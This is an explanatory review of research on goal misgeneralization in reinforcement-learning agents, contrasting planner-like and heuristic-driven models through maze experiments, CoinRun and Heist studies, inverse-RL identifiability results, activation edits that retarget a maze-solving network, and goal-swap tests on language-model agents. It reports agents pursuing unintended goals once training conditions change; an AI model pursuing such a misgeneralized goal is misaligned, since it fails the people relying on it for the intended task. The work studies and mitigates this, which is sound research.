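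The cue-driven mouse feels a pull towards the cheese that weakens with the straight-line distance d, measured in squares, and a constant pull towards the corner:

pull of cheese = 3 · e^(−d/5)

pull of corner = 1.5

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(pull of cheese − pull of corner))

The last line is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the pulls into a probability. When the cheese is 2 squares away, its pull is 2.01 and the mouse chooses it with probability 0.63. At 12 squares, its pull is 0.27 and the mouse chooses it with probability 0.23.

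A planner can also produce this decline, so the decline alone doesn't show that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the behavior. Suppose a second mouse values the cheese at 1 and the corner at 0.7, and discounts both by a factor of 0.95 per step. The corner is always ten steps away, so it is worth 0.7 · 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.42. Cheese n steps away is worth 0.95ⁿ, which is more than 0.42 as long as n is 16 or less. Cheese that is farther away usually has a longer path, so the planner also tends to fetch nearby cheese and ignore distant cheese. It switches to the corner as soon as the path to the cheese exceeds 16 steps, but because some paths wind more than others, the share of mazes in which it picks the cheese falls gradually as d grows.

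An experimenter can separate the two by changing the path without moving the cheese, or the reverse:

| Maze | Straight-line distance | Steps to cheese | Planner's value for cheese | Planner's choice | Cue-driven mouse: P(cheese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 4 | 0.81 | Cheese | 0.63 |
| Long wall | 2 | 20 | 0.36 | Corner | 0.63 |
| Short wall | 2 | 14 | 0.49 | Cheese | 0.63 |
| Corridor | 12 | 14 | 0.49 | Cheese | 0.23 |

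The long wall makes the planner switch to the corner but doesn't affect the cue-driven mouse, whose formula contains only the straight-line distance d. Between the last two mazes, the path stays the same and d grows, so only the cue-driven mouse changes its choice.

Peli and Alex, two shard theory researchers, applied this reasoning to a real maze-solving network. They argue that if an agent discounts over time and places fixed values on the cheese and the corner, only the number of steps to each should affect its choice. An effect of straight-line distance would therefore be evidence that the network is not such an agent. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* suggests that the network does show this effect, even though it sees the whole maze at once.

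The wall test could misclassify both kinds of agent. Heuristics could respond to path length if it had predicted reward in training, so a mouse that gives up on the cheese behind a long wall is not necessarily planning. A planner that has no time to trace every path might use straight-line distance as a rough estimate, which would make it look cue-driven. Letting the mouse walk through the maze first should correct a planner's estimate, but would have less effect on a heuristic that responds to straight-line distance.

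An agent that sometimes moves at random is less likely to complete a long path than a short one, so it will reach distant cheese less often even if it always tries. So when Peli and Alex edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path, they measured the probability that the agent's first move at the junction was towards the cheese, rather than how often the agent reached the cheese.

### What failure looks like

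The models also predict different failures. A factored agent can fail in either of the ways that Ngo and colleagues distinguish, through a wrong goal or through incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. In a simulated landscape full of obstacles, it had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know at the start, and it learned to follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the experimenters substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one. It steered around the obstacles skillfully while repeatedly incurring penalties, although it could observe its past rewards. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

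The first failure lowered the score more. The agent that followed the wrong bot scored well below zero, whereas an agent that does nothing in this game usually scores 0 or 1.

On the bundled model, motive and skill should usually fade together, because the same cues activate both. As a maze becomes less like the training mazes, a bundled mouse should become less inclined to go for the cheese and clumsier when it tries. A factored mouse might also become clumsy, but it should keep trying. An experimenter could test whether each mouse gives up sooner in the mazes where it wastes more steps. This isn't decisive, because a factored mouse that knows it is performing badly has a good reason to give up. But if it is giving up only because success seems unlikely, a larger piece of cheese should make it persist for longer.

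Bundled agents should also be competent in each part of a task but inconsistent over the whole of it. For example, the cue-driven mouse behind the long wall starts 2 squares from the cheese, so it sets off for it with probability 0.63. But the only route leads away from the cheese at first. At a junction 8 squares from the cheese, the pull has dropped to 0.61, and the mouse continues with probability only 0.29. It will often walk confidently along the route to the cheese, then change its mind and walk just as confidently to the corner. The planner would never do this, because each step along the route makes the cheese about 5 percent more valuable to it, and no step can increase the value of the corner by more than that.

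Peli and Alex weakly suspect that the real network has inconsistent priorities that depend on where it is in the maze. They point out that statistics from one decision per maze can't establish this. An agent with an unusual but stable goal may make the same first choice as an agent whose priorities change later, so the experimenter has to compare the agent's choices at several positions in the same maze.

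Real failures are often less clear than the one with the bots. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent in a grid where it earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into it. They trained the agent in 25-step games, where monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in 200-step games. Once the monsters were gone, it still picked up too many shields and too few apples, but it didn't always prefer shields. Shah and colleagues place its goal partway between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters.

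A factored agent whose goal gives some weight to both items would behave like this, and so would a bundled agent whose shield heuristic weakens when no monsters are in sight. To distinguish them, one could vary the layout and measure how many extra steps the agent takes for a shield when an apple is nearby. If the agent has a single goal, it should trade shields for apples at the same rate in every layout. If the rate depends on which item is in the center of its view, two competing heuristics describe the agent better.

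The term "goal misgeneralization" does not settle the question either. Shah and colleagues say that an agent's behavior is consistent with a goal if one can view the agent as performing well at that goal, and they explicitly don't require the agent to represent the goal internally. One of their examples is a language model that was given ten worked problems, each with two unknown quantities it had to ask about. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, the model replied, "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. But a heuristic triggered by the word "evaluate" would produce the same question, and few people would say that such a heuristic wants anything.

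### A goal for every record

Defenders of the factored model can always respond to an awkward result by revising the goal. Suppose an observer thinks the cue-driven mouse is a planner with the values given above, then finds that it usually goes for the cheese behind the long wall. The observer could say that the mouse values cheese within three squares at 1.2, perhaps because it can smell it. After discounting for the twenty-step walk around the wall, that cheese is worth 0.43, slightly more than the corner. In the corridor the mouse usually goes to the corner, so the observer adds that cheese more than ten squares away is worth only 0.8. The revised planner makes the mouse's more common choice in all four mazes.

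A utility function can be constructed to fit any policy. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* does this by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent's policy does after each possible history and 0 to anything else. This closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's goal of doing exactly what the policy prescribes, and it fits even a robot that only twitches or one that always picks the action whose name begins with A.

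The factored model therefore makes predictions only if it restricts which goals are allowed. It could require utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given time, not on the history that led there. This would exclude the twitching robot's goal of twitching at every step, but it would also exclude some goals that people have, such as keeping a promise, since the same final state can come about with or without a promise. Rohin Shah points out more generally that utilities over such states can't capture everything we care about.

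The bundled model has the same problem. If the mouse does something unexpected, we can always suppose that it has another heuristic or that a known cue is stronger than we thought. Adding heuristics after every experiment is no better than adding a special case to the utility function for every maze.

Some revisions are still reasonable. Peli and Alex found strong evidence that the real network was more likely to get the cheese when it was a few steps away, and when it was close to the corner. They offer a utility function that might explain both effects. On each turn, the agent gets more value the closer it is to the corner, and it gets a fixed amount for reaching the cheese. It discounts over time and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Such an agent would be reluctant to fetch cheese far from the corner, because each turn of the detour would be spent away from the corner,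 where it gets less value. Peli and Alex doubt that this model would predict the network's choices well, but think it deserves a fair test. Unlike the special values for near and far cheese, it was not tailored to particular mazes, and it makes further predictions. For example, the agent should be more willing to take a detour if every part of the maze is equally close to the corner.

### Attribute the goal first, then test it

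An observer can guard against after-the-fact revisions by settling on a goal using one set of changes and then predicting the agent's behavior under another. The revised planner fits all four mazes in the table, so testing it requires a fifth. In this maze the cheese is still 2 squares away, but the path to it is longer, at 30 steps. Even at the special value of 1.2, the cheese is worth only 0.26, so the observer has to predict that the mouse will go to the corner. The cue-driven mouse still picks the cheese with probability 0.63. After a few trials, the observer would have to abandon the goal or add another exception.

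The observer also has to specify the goal in enough detail beforehand. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the case of cheese that a mouse could only eat later. An observer who attributes only "the goal of cheese" to the mouse could claim success whether or not it went for that cheese.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this procedure can succeed. They consider an agent that maximizes a reward while also keeping its choices somewhat varied, and an observer who knows its policy and how each action changes its situation. In a single environment, the observer can assign any long-run value to each situation and still find a reward that would produce the same policy:

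r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here v(s) is the arbitrary value of being in situation s, γ is the discount factor, and λ is how much the agent cares about variety. With 100 situations, the observer can freely choose 100 numbers.

A second environment removes most of this freedom, because the same reward must now fit both policies. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, only one reward fits, apart from a constant added everywhere, which doesn't affect behavior. They tested this in a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, where the agent slipped to a random neighboring square 40 percent of the time in one version and 20 percent in the other. The observer could recover the reward from these two versions, and also from two versions that differed only in how heavily the agent discounted the future.

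These equations assume that the agent has a reward, but they also suggest a way to test that assumption. Each move from each square of the grid gives one equation, so there are 400 equations. There are only 200 unknowns, which are the values of the 100 squares in each of two environments. If the agent has one stable reward, its policies will satisfy all the equations. If its policies come from a collection of triggered responses, the equations will usually have no solution. Real data are noisy, so in practice an observer would measure how closely the best-fitting reward matches the data. The test works only if the reward has to be the same in both environments, because every pair of policies has a solution when the reward can depend on the environment.

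Sometimes an observer can predict an agent's behavior without fully knowing its reward. Rolland and colleagues added a wind to the grid that the agent couldn't influence and that pushed it one square in a random direction. They prove that watching the agent in any number of such environments never completely determines its reward. But after watching it under four different wind patterns, they could predict the best policy for any other pattern. In general, such predictions require that watching the agent in the new environment would add no information about its reward beyond what the earlier environments gave.

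This condition helps identify good tests of the factored model. When it holds, every reward that fits the earlier observations leads to the same prediction, so the observer can't explain a failed prediction by having picked the wrong reward. Otherwise, a failure may only mean that the agent's goal includes something the earlier environments never brought out. For example, a mouse that has only seen cheese and corners may turn out to avoid water, which would tell us little about whether its goals and skills are separate.

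A failure could still have other causes. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow the paper's idealized model of choice, and trained networks may not either. The agent may also misunderstand the new environment, as in Bellot and colleagues' example of the medical AI. Before the test, the experimenter should therefore let the agent learn what has changed, without rewarding the tested behavior. For example, the mouse could explore the new walls while there is no cheese in the maze.

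## Game-playing networks: what they pursue when the game is altered

Neural networks that play simple video games suit tests like these because an experimenter can change the level and then look inside the network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained networks to play games well in Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically, then moved or replaced the things that had earned them points. Each network trained on 100,000 levels with only the screen's pixels as input, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes.

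### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of the level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin always stood against a wall at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. The coin still had a slight effect, because the agent missed it less often than they estimated an agent that couldn't see the coin would.

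A similar thing happened to a simulated mouse that learned to solve mazes with cheese in the top-right corner. When the cheese moved, the mouse still went to the corner. These results fit both models, just as the robot fetching a red cushion did. The CoinRun agent could be a planner whose goal is to reach the end of the level, or a set of rules for running right and jumping over whatever is in the way.

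Langosco and colleagues also ran the surplus-key experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite. The agent needed only half of the keys but tended to collect all of them before opening the last box. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach these pictures. Since it already had those keys, its behavior looks more like a response to the sight of a key than a plan to own as many as possible, although a planner that wanted keys and didn't understand the display would make the same mistake.

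The training algorithm builds two connected parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and its estimates were about the same with or without a visible coin. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been, but the actor continued through the wall all 114 times it got there.

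The critic only helps to train the actor and has no influence on its moves afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that the critic is the agent's utility function u or that the agent acted against its own goal. It does show that an engineer who tried to read the agent's goal from the critic would have mispredicted what the agent did at the wall.

### Wrong goal or lost skill

To distinguish goal misgeneralization from a loss of competence, Langosco and colleagues adapt a method called "agents and devices", which Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in 2018. It compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent took:

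p_agent(τ) = Σ_R η(R) · p(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d η(d) · p(τ | d)

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. In the first, the agent is pursuing a goal R, such as reaching a certain square, and p(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would take this path. In the second, the agent is a device d, a fixed rule that turns an observation into a move. The weights η are how plausible each goal or rule was considered beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and its paths there are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing a goal than if it is following a fixed rule.

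They checked this definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, using paths that they had scripted themselves:

| Scripted path | Probability that an agent produced it |
|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random steps unless it meets a memorized route | 0.07 |

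The formulas classify all four paths as intended. Since no trained network produced these paths, the result supports the definition but doesn't show what networks have learned. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as games get larger.

The method also would not help much in choosing between the factored and bundled models. The devices in this experiment respond only to the type of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. A bundled mouse with rules about corners and colored tiles can walk straight to a corner, so the method would classify it as an agent. The formulas also treat each path separately, so if the mouse goes to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in the next, each path can count as strong evidence of an agent, but with a different goal.

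Shah and colleagues' definition requires no internal goal, and they make no such comparison with devices. They add a different condition: the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. This means it could learn to do the task well with a little further training or a suitable prompt, much faster than a system starting from nothing. Suppose a mouse can't see cheese on a dark floor and walks purposefully to the corner. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this would be goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would count it as a failure of capability if brief retraining couldn't get the mouse to fetch the cheese.

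This condition also helps test whether the mouse's navigation skill is separable from its goal. If a mouse that has always gone to corners needs very little retraining to fetch cheese anywhere, its navigation skill was probably already available for another goal. If it has to learn to navigate again, the skill was tied to the old goal.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows how an agent's growing skill can change its situation. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so clumsy that trees were always plentiful, and chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly everything and earned almost nothing for a long time. Shah and colleagues describe this period as pursuit of the wrong goal, chopping as fast as possible. The agent eventually learned to leave the trees alone when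 there were six or fewer and to chop readily when there were seven or more. A rule triggered by the number of trees easily describes this final policy, but a planner that cared about the long-term harvest could behave in exactly the same way.

Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples prove that it can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

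### Adding variety to training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Agents in mazes needed more varied training. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right of the maze, and trained separate networks with regions of different sizes. Networks trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. If a planner could identify the right goal from a few unusual levels, we might expect a quicker change. Gradual improvement is easier to explain if each new placement strengthens a tendency to approach cheese in that part of the maze, although a planner could also have a goal that combines cheese with location.

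*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why the usual training objective can leave such tendencies in place. Most methods maximize the average reward over the training levels. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of a thousand. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses only 0.1 percent of the possible reward, and training may stop before correcting such a small loss. The alternative is to minimize the worst regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. The mouse's regret in the rare level is as large as it can be, and this objective counts it in full even though the level is rare.

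The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximizes average performance, but not training that approximately minimizes worst-case regret. In experiments with automatically generated grid worlds, ordinary training on random levels again produced goal misgeneralization. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The result helps designers whichever model is right, because the proof concerns the agent's behavior and assumes nothing about how the agent is built.

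Goal misgeneralization can occur even in a policy that consists only of rules. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision trees, which choose a move by answering a series of yes-or-no questions about the agent's observations. In one game, the agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top-right corner during training. People can read the tree and detect that it has learned to pursue the wrong thing. A revised tree solved levels in which the goal and the lava moved around.

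### A preference that depends on luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to move a simulated mouse to a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to pursue the color rather than the shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that the game shrinks its images before the network receives them, which made lines vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. So they redrew the objects to keep both visible, and used small mazes without dead ends. They then repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial parameters and the levels it sees.

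As before, most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute these results to the way screens make yellow, by mixing red and green light. The network receives red, green and blue as separate images, so it can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green image. An agent that uses the green image can't see a red line on a black background, but it can see a yellow gem.

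To test this, they measured how strongly each agent preferred a green line to a red one, which accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. So the choice of color image explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for color over shape. In a rare exception, only one of the 512 agents that learned to reach a white line both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

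Both the factored and bundled models can explain why agents with nearly the same skill pursued different things. The factored model attributes this to different values combined with similar skills. But a bundled agent with the rule "move towards the bright patch in the green image" would differ just as much from one that used the red image. The agents differed in their detectors, which both models need. The results also show that researchers should be careful about generalizing from a single trained network, since another run of the same program can produce an agent with different preferences.

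### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Peli, Alex and several colleagues studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze-solving networks. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetches it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* tries to predict whether the mouse will go to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes with a junction where the two paths divide, the mouse got the cheese 71.4 percent of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time, and the table shows its accuracy when one distance is left out.

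| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from junction to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without the number of steps from junction to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |

The larger each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to get the cheese. The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues.

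Unlike the number of steps, the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese should not affect a discounting planner. It still has an effect when the regression controls for the number of steps, but a weak one. Leaving it out lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and the two distances are so closely correlated (0.886) that their effects are hard to separate. The researchers are more cautious about it than about the number of steps. They also ran the regression on 13 versions of the network that had trained with regions of different sizes. More steps made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese in all 13. Greater straight-line distance did so in nine, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one.

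The distance between the cheese and the corner is a much better predictor of whether the mouse goes for the cheese. In one maze, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese, but in another it won't make a two-square detour for cheese that is farther from the corner. An agent that valued cheese equally everywhere would find the shorter detour more attractive. According to shard theory, cheese near the corner should activate the cheese shard most strongly, because all the mouse's past rewards came from cheese there. Peli and Alex's utility function, which gives the mouse value on each turn for being close to the corner, might also explain the choice.

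In training, the cheese could be anywhere in a block of 25 squares, so a mouse that went to the corner and stopped would often have missed it. A comment on the blog version of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* argues from this that the network learned several goals that are active in different places, rather than the single reward-maximizing goal that some accounts of training would predict. Heading up and right while far from the cheese, then approaching it once near, would have earned full reward in training. Another reader doubts that anyone held the view the comment criticizes.

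Other evidence suggests that the tendency to move towards the corner is partly independent of cheese. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) found that a maze-solving network kept moving towards the top right even when the maze had no explicit goal, which planning aimed only at reaching cheese would not explain.

### Changing the target from inside

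Many of these explanations are consistent with the network's behavior, so the researchers looked inside it. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, or activations, that it recomputes at every step. The researchers found 11 channels in which high activations follow the cheese around the maze.

To check what these 11 channels do, they ran the network on one maze with the channels' activations replaced by those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the junction in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the location of the cheese, but also something else that affects behavior.

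The result was less striking when averaged over every square of 30 mazes. The swap changed the mouse's move probabilities by 1.26 percent when the swapped-in values came from a maze with cheese in a random location, and by 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same location. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. The researchers had expected a bigger contrast, but noted that an average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

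The researchers then tried retargeting the mouse. They set one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, in channel 55 of the 11 channels, to a high value. Without any retraining, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. It could still find its way through the maze.

Editing the channels gave only partial control over where the mouse went. To measure this control, the researchers removed the cheese, aimed the mouse at each square in turn and calculated the typical probability of a correct move along the direct route. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. If every move had those probabilities, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 1.3 or 2.6 percent of the time, though it could still arrive after some wandering. The mouse was hardest to steer to squares far from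 the path to the top-right corner. Real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

This partly supports the factored model. If the mouse's skills had worked for only one destination, it could not have followed the edits at all. But a fully reusable ability to navigate should work equally well throughout the maze, and the mouse's worked best in the places it had visited most often during training.

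### Beliefs and motives

A reader of the blog post objected that channel 55 may simply encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. If someone falsely tells you that your favorite café has moved across the street, you will cross the street, but your tastes won't have changed. In the factored model, the edit would have changed the mouse's information about its situation, not u.

The researchers replied that any motive must consist of smaller operations that aren't motives themselves. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they mean the whole circuit that attracts the mouse to a place, so changing that place counts as changing the motivation. They added that several channels encode the location of the cheese, but each appears to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The reader accepted that motives are made of simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably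 control an agent that makes complicated plans. To get such an agent to put red balls in a blue basket, one would have to work out which false beliefs would make it do so. The researchers agreed.

The experiment's details mostly support the reader's interpretation. When the swapped activations came from a maze with cheese near the corner, the mouse went for that location, but when the cheese was far from the corner, the mouse ignored it. The mouse treated the false cheese much as it treats real cheese, so the edit seems to have moved the target without changing how much the mouse wanted it.

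Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers recorded the activations for a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it from the activations at every step made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its movements somewhat incoherent, so the effect wasn't due to general damage. But the mouse often behaved exactly as if the cheese weren't there, and a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original place. Adding the vector had no effect. That makes sense if the vector controls whether the mouse sees cheese at a certain place, rather than how keen it is, since the mouse can already see the cheese.

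Adding a similar "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. If the network stored an adjustable weight for each motive, these edits should work in both directions. However, the researchers could combine the two interventions to make the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner. This surprised them because training had not prepared the network for either edit.

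### Four targets in one network

A maze with one piece of cheese can't show how a network chooses among several targets it has learned to pursue. To extend the maze study, a researcher therefore trained a smaller network on Heist, another Procgen game. The agent has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem.

For the main test, the researcher put the four objects in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze and removed all the locks. The agent could go straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first in 93 percent of trials. A planner that wanted the gem and understood what keys are for would have skipped the keys. The agent may have been following a rule triggered by the sight of a blue key. It may also have been a planner that had come to value keys for themselves, or one that had never learned that a key is useless without a lock, because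 training levels with keys always had locks.

The researcher then added the same number to every activation in one layer of the network. With an increase of 4.8, the agent went to the green key first in 94 percent of trials, and with a decrease of 5.8, it went to the red key first in 52 percent. The agent still navigated competently, although larger shifts made it more likely to collect nothing.

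This worked because the network used the same channels for all three keys and the gem, with a different average activation for each. Large negative activations marked the parts of the maze where the agent still had something to do, and they rose towards zero as it collected each object. Raising all the activations therefore imitated a later stage of the game, after the blue key was gone. This explains the switch to green, but not why lowering the activations would favor red. Here too, the edit may have changed how the agent represented its situation without changing its preferences.

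A more selective edit set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, even though nothing blocked its way to the others. When the researcher shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the edited arms whichever objects they held, so the edit affected where the agent went rather than which object it pursued.

Heist provides some of the better evidence that a network can reuse a skill, because much of the same machinery served all four targets. In the purest bundled model, the agent would have separate heuristics for reaching blue keys and green keys, each with its own way of navigating. The researcher also trained simple classifiers to read information from each layer. They identified the current target best in the early layers, with up to 99.3 percent accuracy, and the direction of the next move best in a later layer,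 with 67.3 percent. This is roughly the order we would expect if the network first selects a target and then works out how to reach it, although a classifier can find information that the network never uses.

This reuse is also limited evidence for a goal slot, because training rewarded the agent for completing levels in which it had to reach all four objects, so its navigation had plenty of practice with each. A goal slot should also accept a target that the agent has never pursued. One could test this by adding an object that was never useful in training, trying to direct the agent to it by intervening inside the network, and checking whether the agent navigates there as well as it does to a key.

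Another problem is that large edits can push a network into states that never occur when it plays normally. In Heist, most successful edits to individual channels needed values more extreme than 99.9 percent of those the network normally produces. Such an edit might redirect the agent through a mechanism that the network never uses to choose its own targets. Setting activations to zero is more trustworthy in this respect because zero is within their normal range. The detailed results also come mainly from one small network at one stage of its training, and some channels changed roles as training continued.

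*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* looks for goals inside a small agent in an open-ended game. It was inspired by "retargeting the search", John Wentworth's 2022 proposal to find the part of an advanced AI that looks for ways to achieve goals and point it at a different goal. The paper found no general goal-reasoning ability that could be redirected in this way. It did find evidence of "partially-retargetable goal-specific reflexes", presumably learned responses that each serve a particular goal but can sometimes be redirected by an experimenter.

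## Language-model agents: changing the goal while the situation stays fixed

The maze-solving network had no input for a goal, so researchers could redirect it only by editing its activations. A language-model agent, which chooses actions such as clicking a link or opening a drawer, usually receives its goal as text. An experimenter can therefore change the goal by rewriting one sentence, without changing anything else, as in the household-games test described earlier. An agent passes such a goal-swap test only if it chooses a suitable action under both goals.

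Like outcome devaluation, the test changes the value of outcomes without changing which actions produce them. But devaluation only gives an agent a reason to stop, whereas a new goal requires it to do something else. In devaluation, a rat learns from experience that it no longer wants sugar, while a language model reads its new goal in the same text that describes the room. The closest human equivalent is the experiment in which people heard that some coins would now lose them points.

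### Habitual errors in household games

Guo and colleagues built their test from 134 household games that the agent had not trained on, with tasks such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. They took seven evenly spaced states from a solution to each game and, at each state, paired the original goal with up to three alternatives. After they removed pairs with an impossible or already completed goal, 986 pairs from 109 games remained. In 812 of these, no single action helped with both goals.

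The agent that got 19.5 percent of these pairs right was a language model with 3 billion parameters, which the researchers had tuned on 16,247 steps from demonstrations. It got 55.4 percent of single decisions right, while an agent that ignored the goal and always did something useful for one of the two would get 50 percent. If the model's choices under the two goals had been independent, it would have got both right in about 31 percent of pairs. Its lower score suggests that the situation tended to lead it to the same action under both goals.

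Guo and colleagues call an action a habitual error if it would have been right for the other goal. These errors made up about 23 percent of the model's decisions. This measures habits only roughly, because a model could also make such an error by misreading its goal, and a habit could trigger an action that serves neither goal.

The model's mistakes do not seem to come from a lack of information about what its actions do. Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the model's activations just before an action, whether an object would end up held, inside a container, hot, clean or cool. The classifiers were at least 97 percent accurate, even when the same action had different results at different points in a game. They did nearly as well on the original model, before it had trained on any household games. For the held and container predictions, accuracy was only 65 to 68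 percent on a network of the same design with random parameters.

This suggests that the model had much of the world model T that a planner would need but often failed to use it for the stated goal. That is a problem both for a clean factored account of this agent and for the purest bundled model, in which knowledge exists only inside particular heuristics. Shard theory's shared world model fits better, as does a mixed model in which triggered responses often override a planner.

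### Training on varied goals

The researchers then tried to make the agent pay more attention to its goal, using a training method called EVOKE. They stopped the agent at various states in training games and added other goals it could pursue from there. They tried several actions from each state and used a larger language model to judge which results helped with each goal. They then trained the agent to rank the helpful actions above unhelpful ones it was likely to choose. EVOKE used 1,482 combinations of state and goal, about 9 percent of the number of decisions in the original demonstrations.

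The table compares EVOKE with other ways of training the same agent. Some figures follow from the differences that Guo and colleagues report.

| Training | Unseen games completed | Correct under both goals | Habitual errors, share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 60.4% | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Added ranking, original goals only | 85.9% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Added imitation, varied goals | 84.3% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
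| EVOKE: added ranking, varied goals | 91.8% | 46.8% | 6.4% |

The second row shows that an agent can become much better at finishing unfamiliar games while improving only slightly on the goal-swap test. The agent made fewer invalid moves, for instance, but its single decisions in the test were no more accurate. High scores in new environments are therefore weak evidence that an agent's goal controls its skills.

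Adding varied goals improved the goal-swap score much more. The agent needed relatively little further training, so it could probably already use much of the required skill for other goals. That favors the factored model. But the new goals were household chores much like the old ones, so the agent may still have treated each instruction as a cue for a separate rule.

EVOKE's agent still failed more than half of the pairs. Based on the figures in the table, at most about a quarter of its remaining errors were habitual. The others suited neither goal, so they could reflect poor judgment or a habit that this measure misses.

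Another comparison suggests that weakening old tendencies was an important part of the improvement. When training ranked helpful actions above the ones the agent favored, the agent completed 91.8 percent of unseen games. When training ranked them above random actions instead, it completed 74.6 percent. We would expect this under a mixed model, since training has to weaken the responses that compete with the planner. But it could also happen without one, because correcting the mistakes a system is most likely to make is often the most useful, whatever its internal structure.

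The models in the study's main tables are small, with 1.7, 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the study ran the goal-swap test only on the 3-billion-parameter model. The 19.5 percent result shows the lasting effect that training on demonstrations can have on a model of that size, but not how often the largest current agents make habitual errors. The test also scored the listed actions directly, without letting the model reason first. A model that restated its goal before acting might do better.

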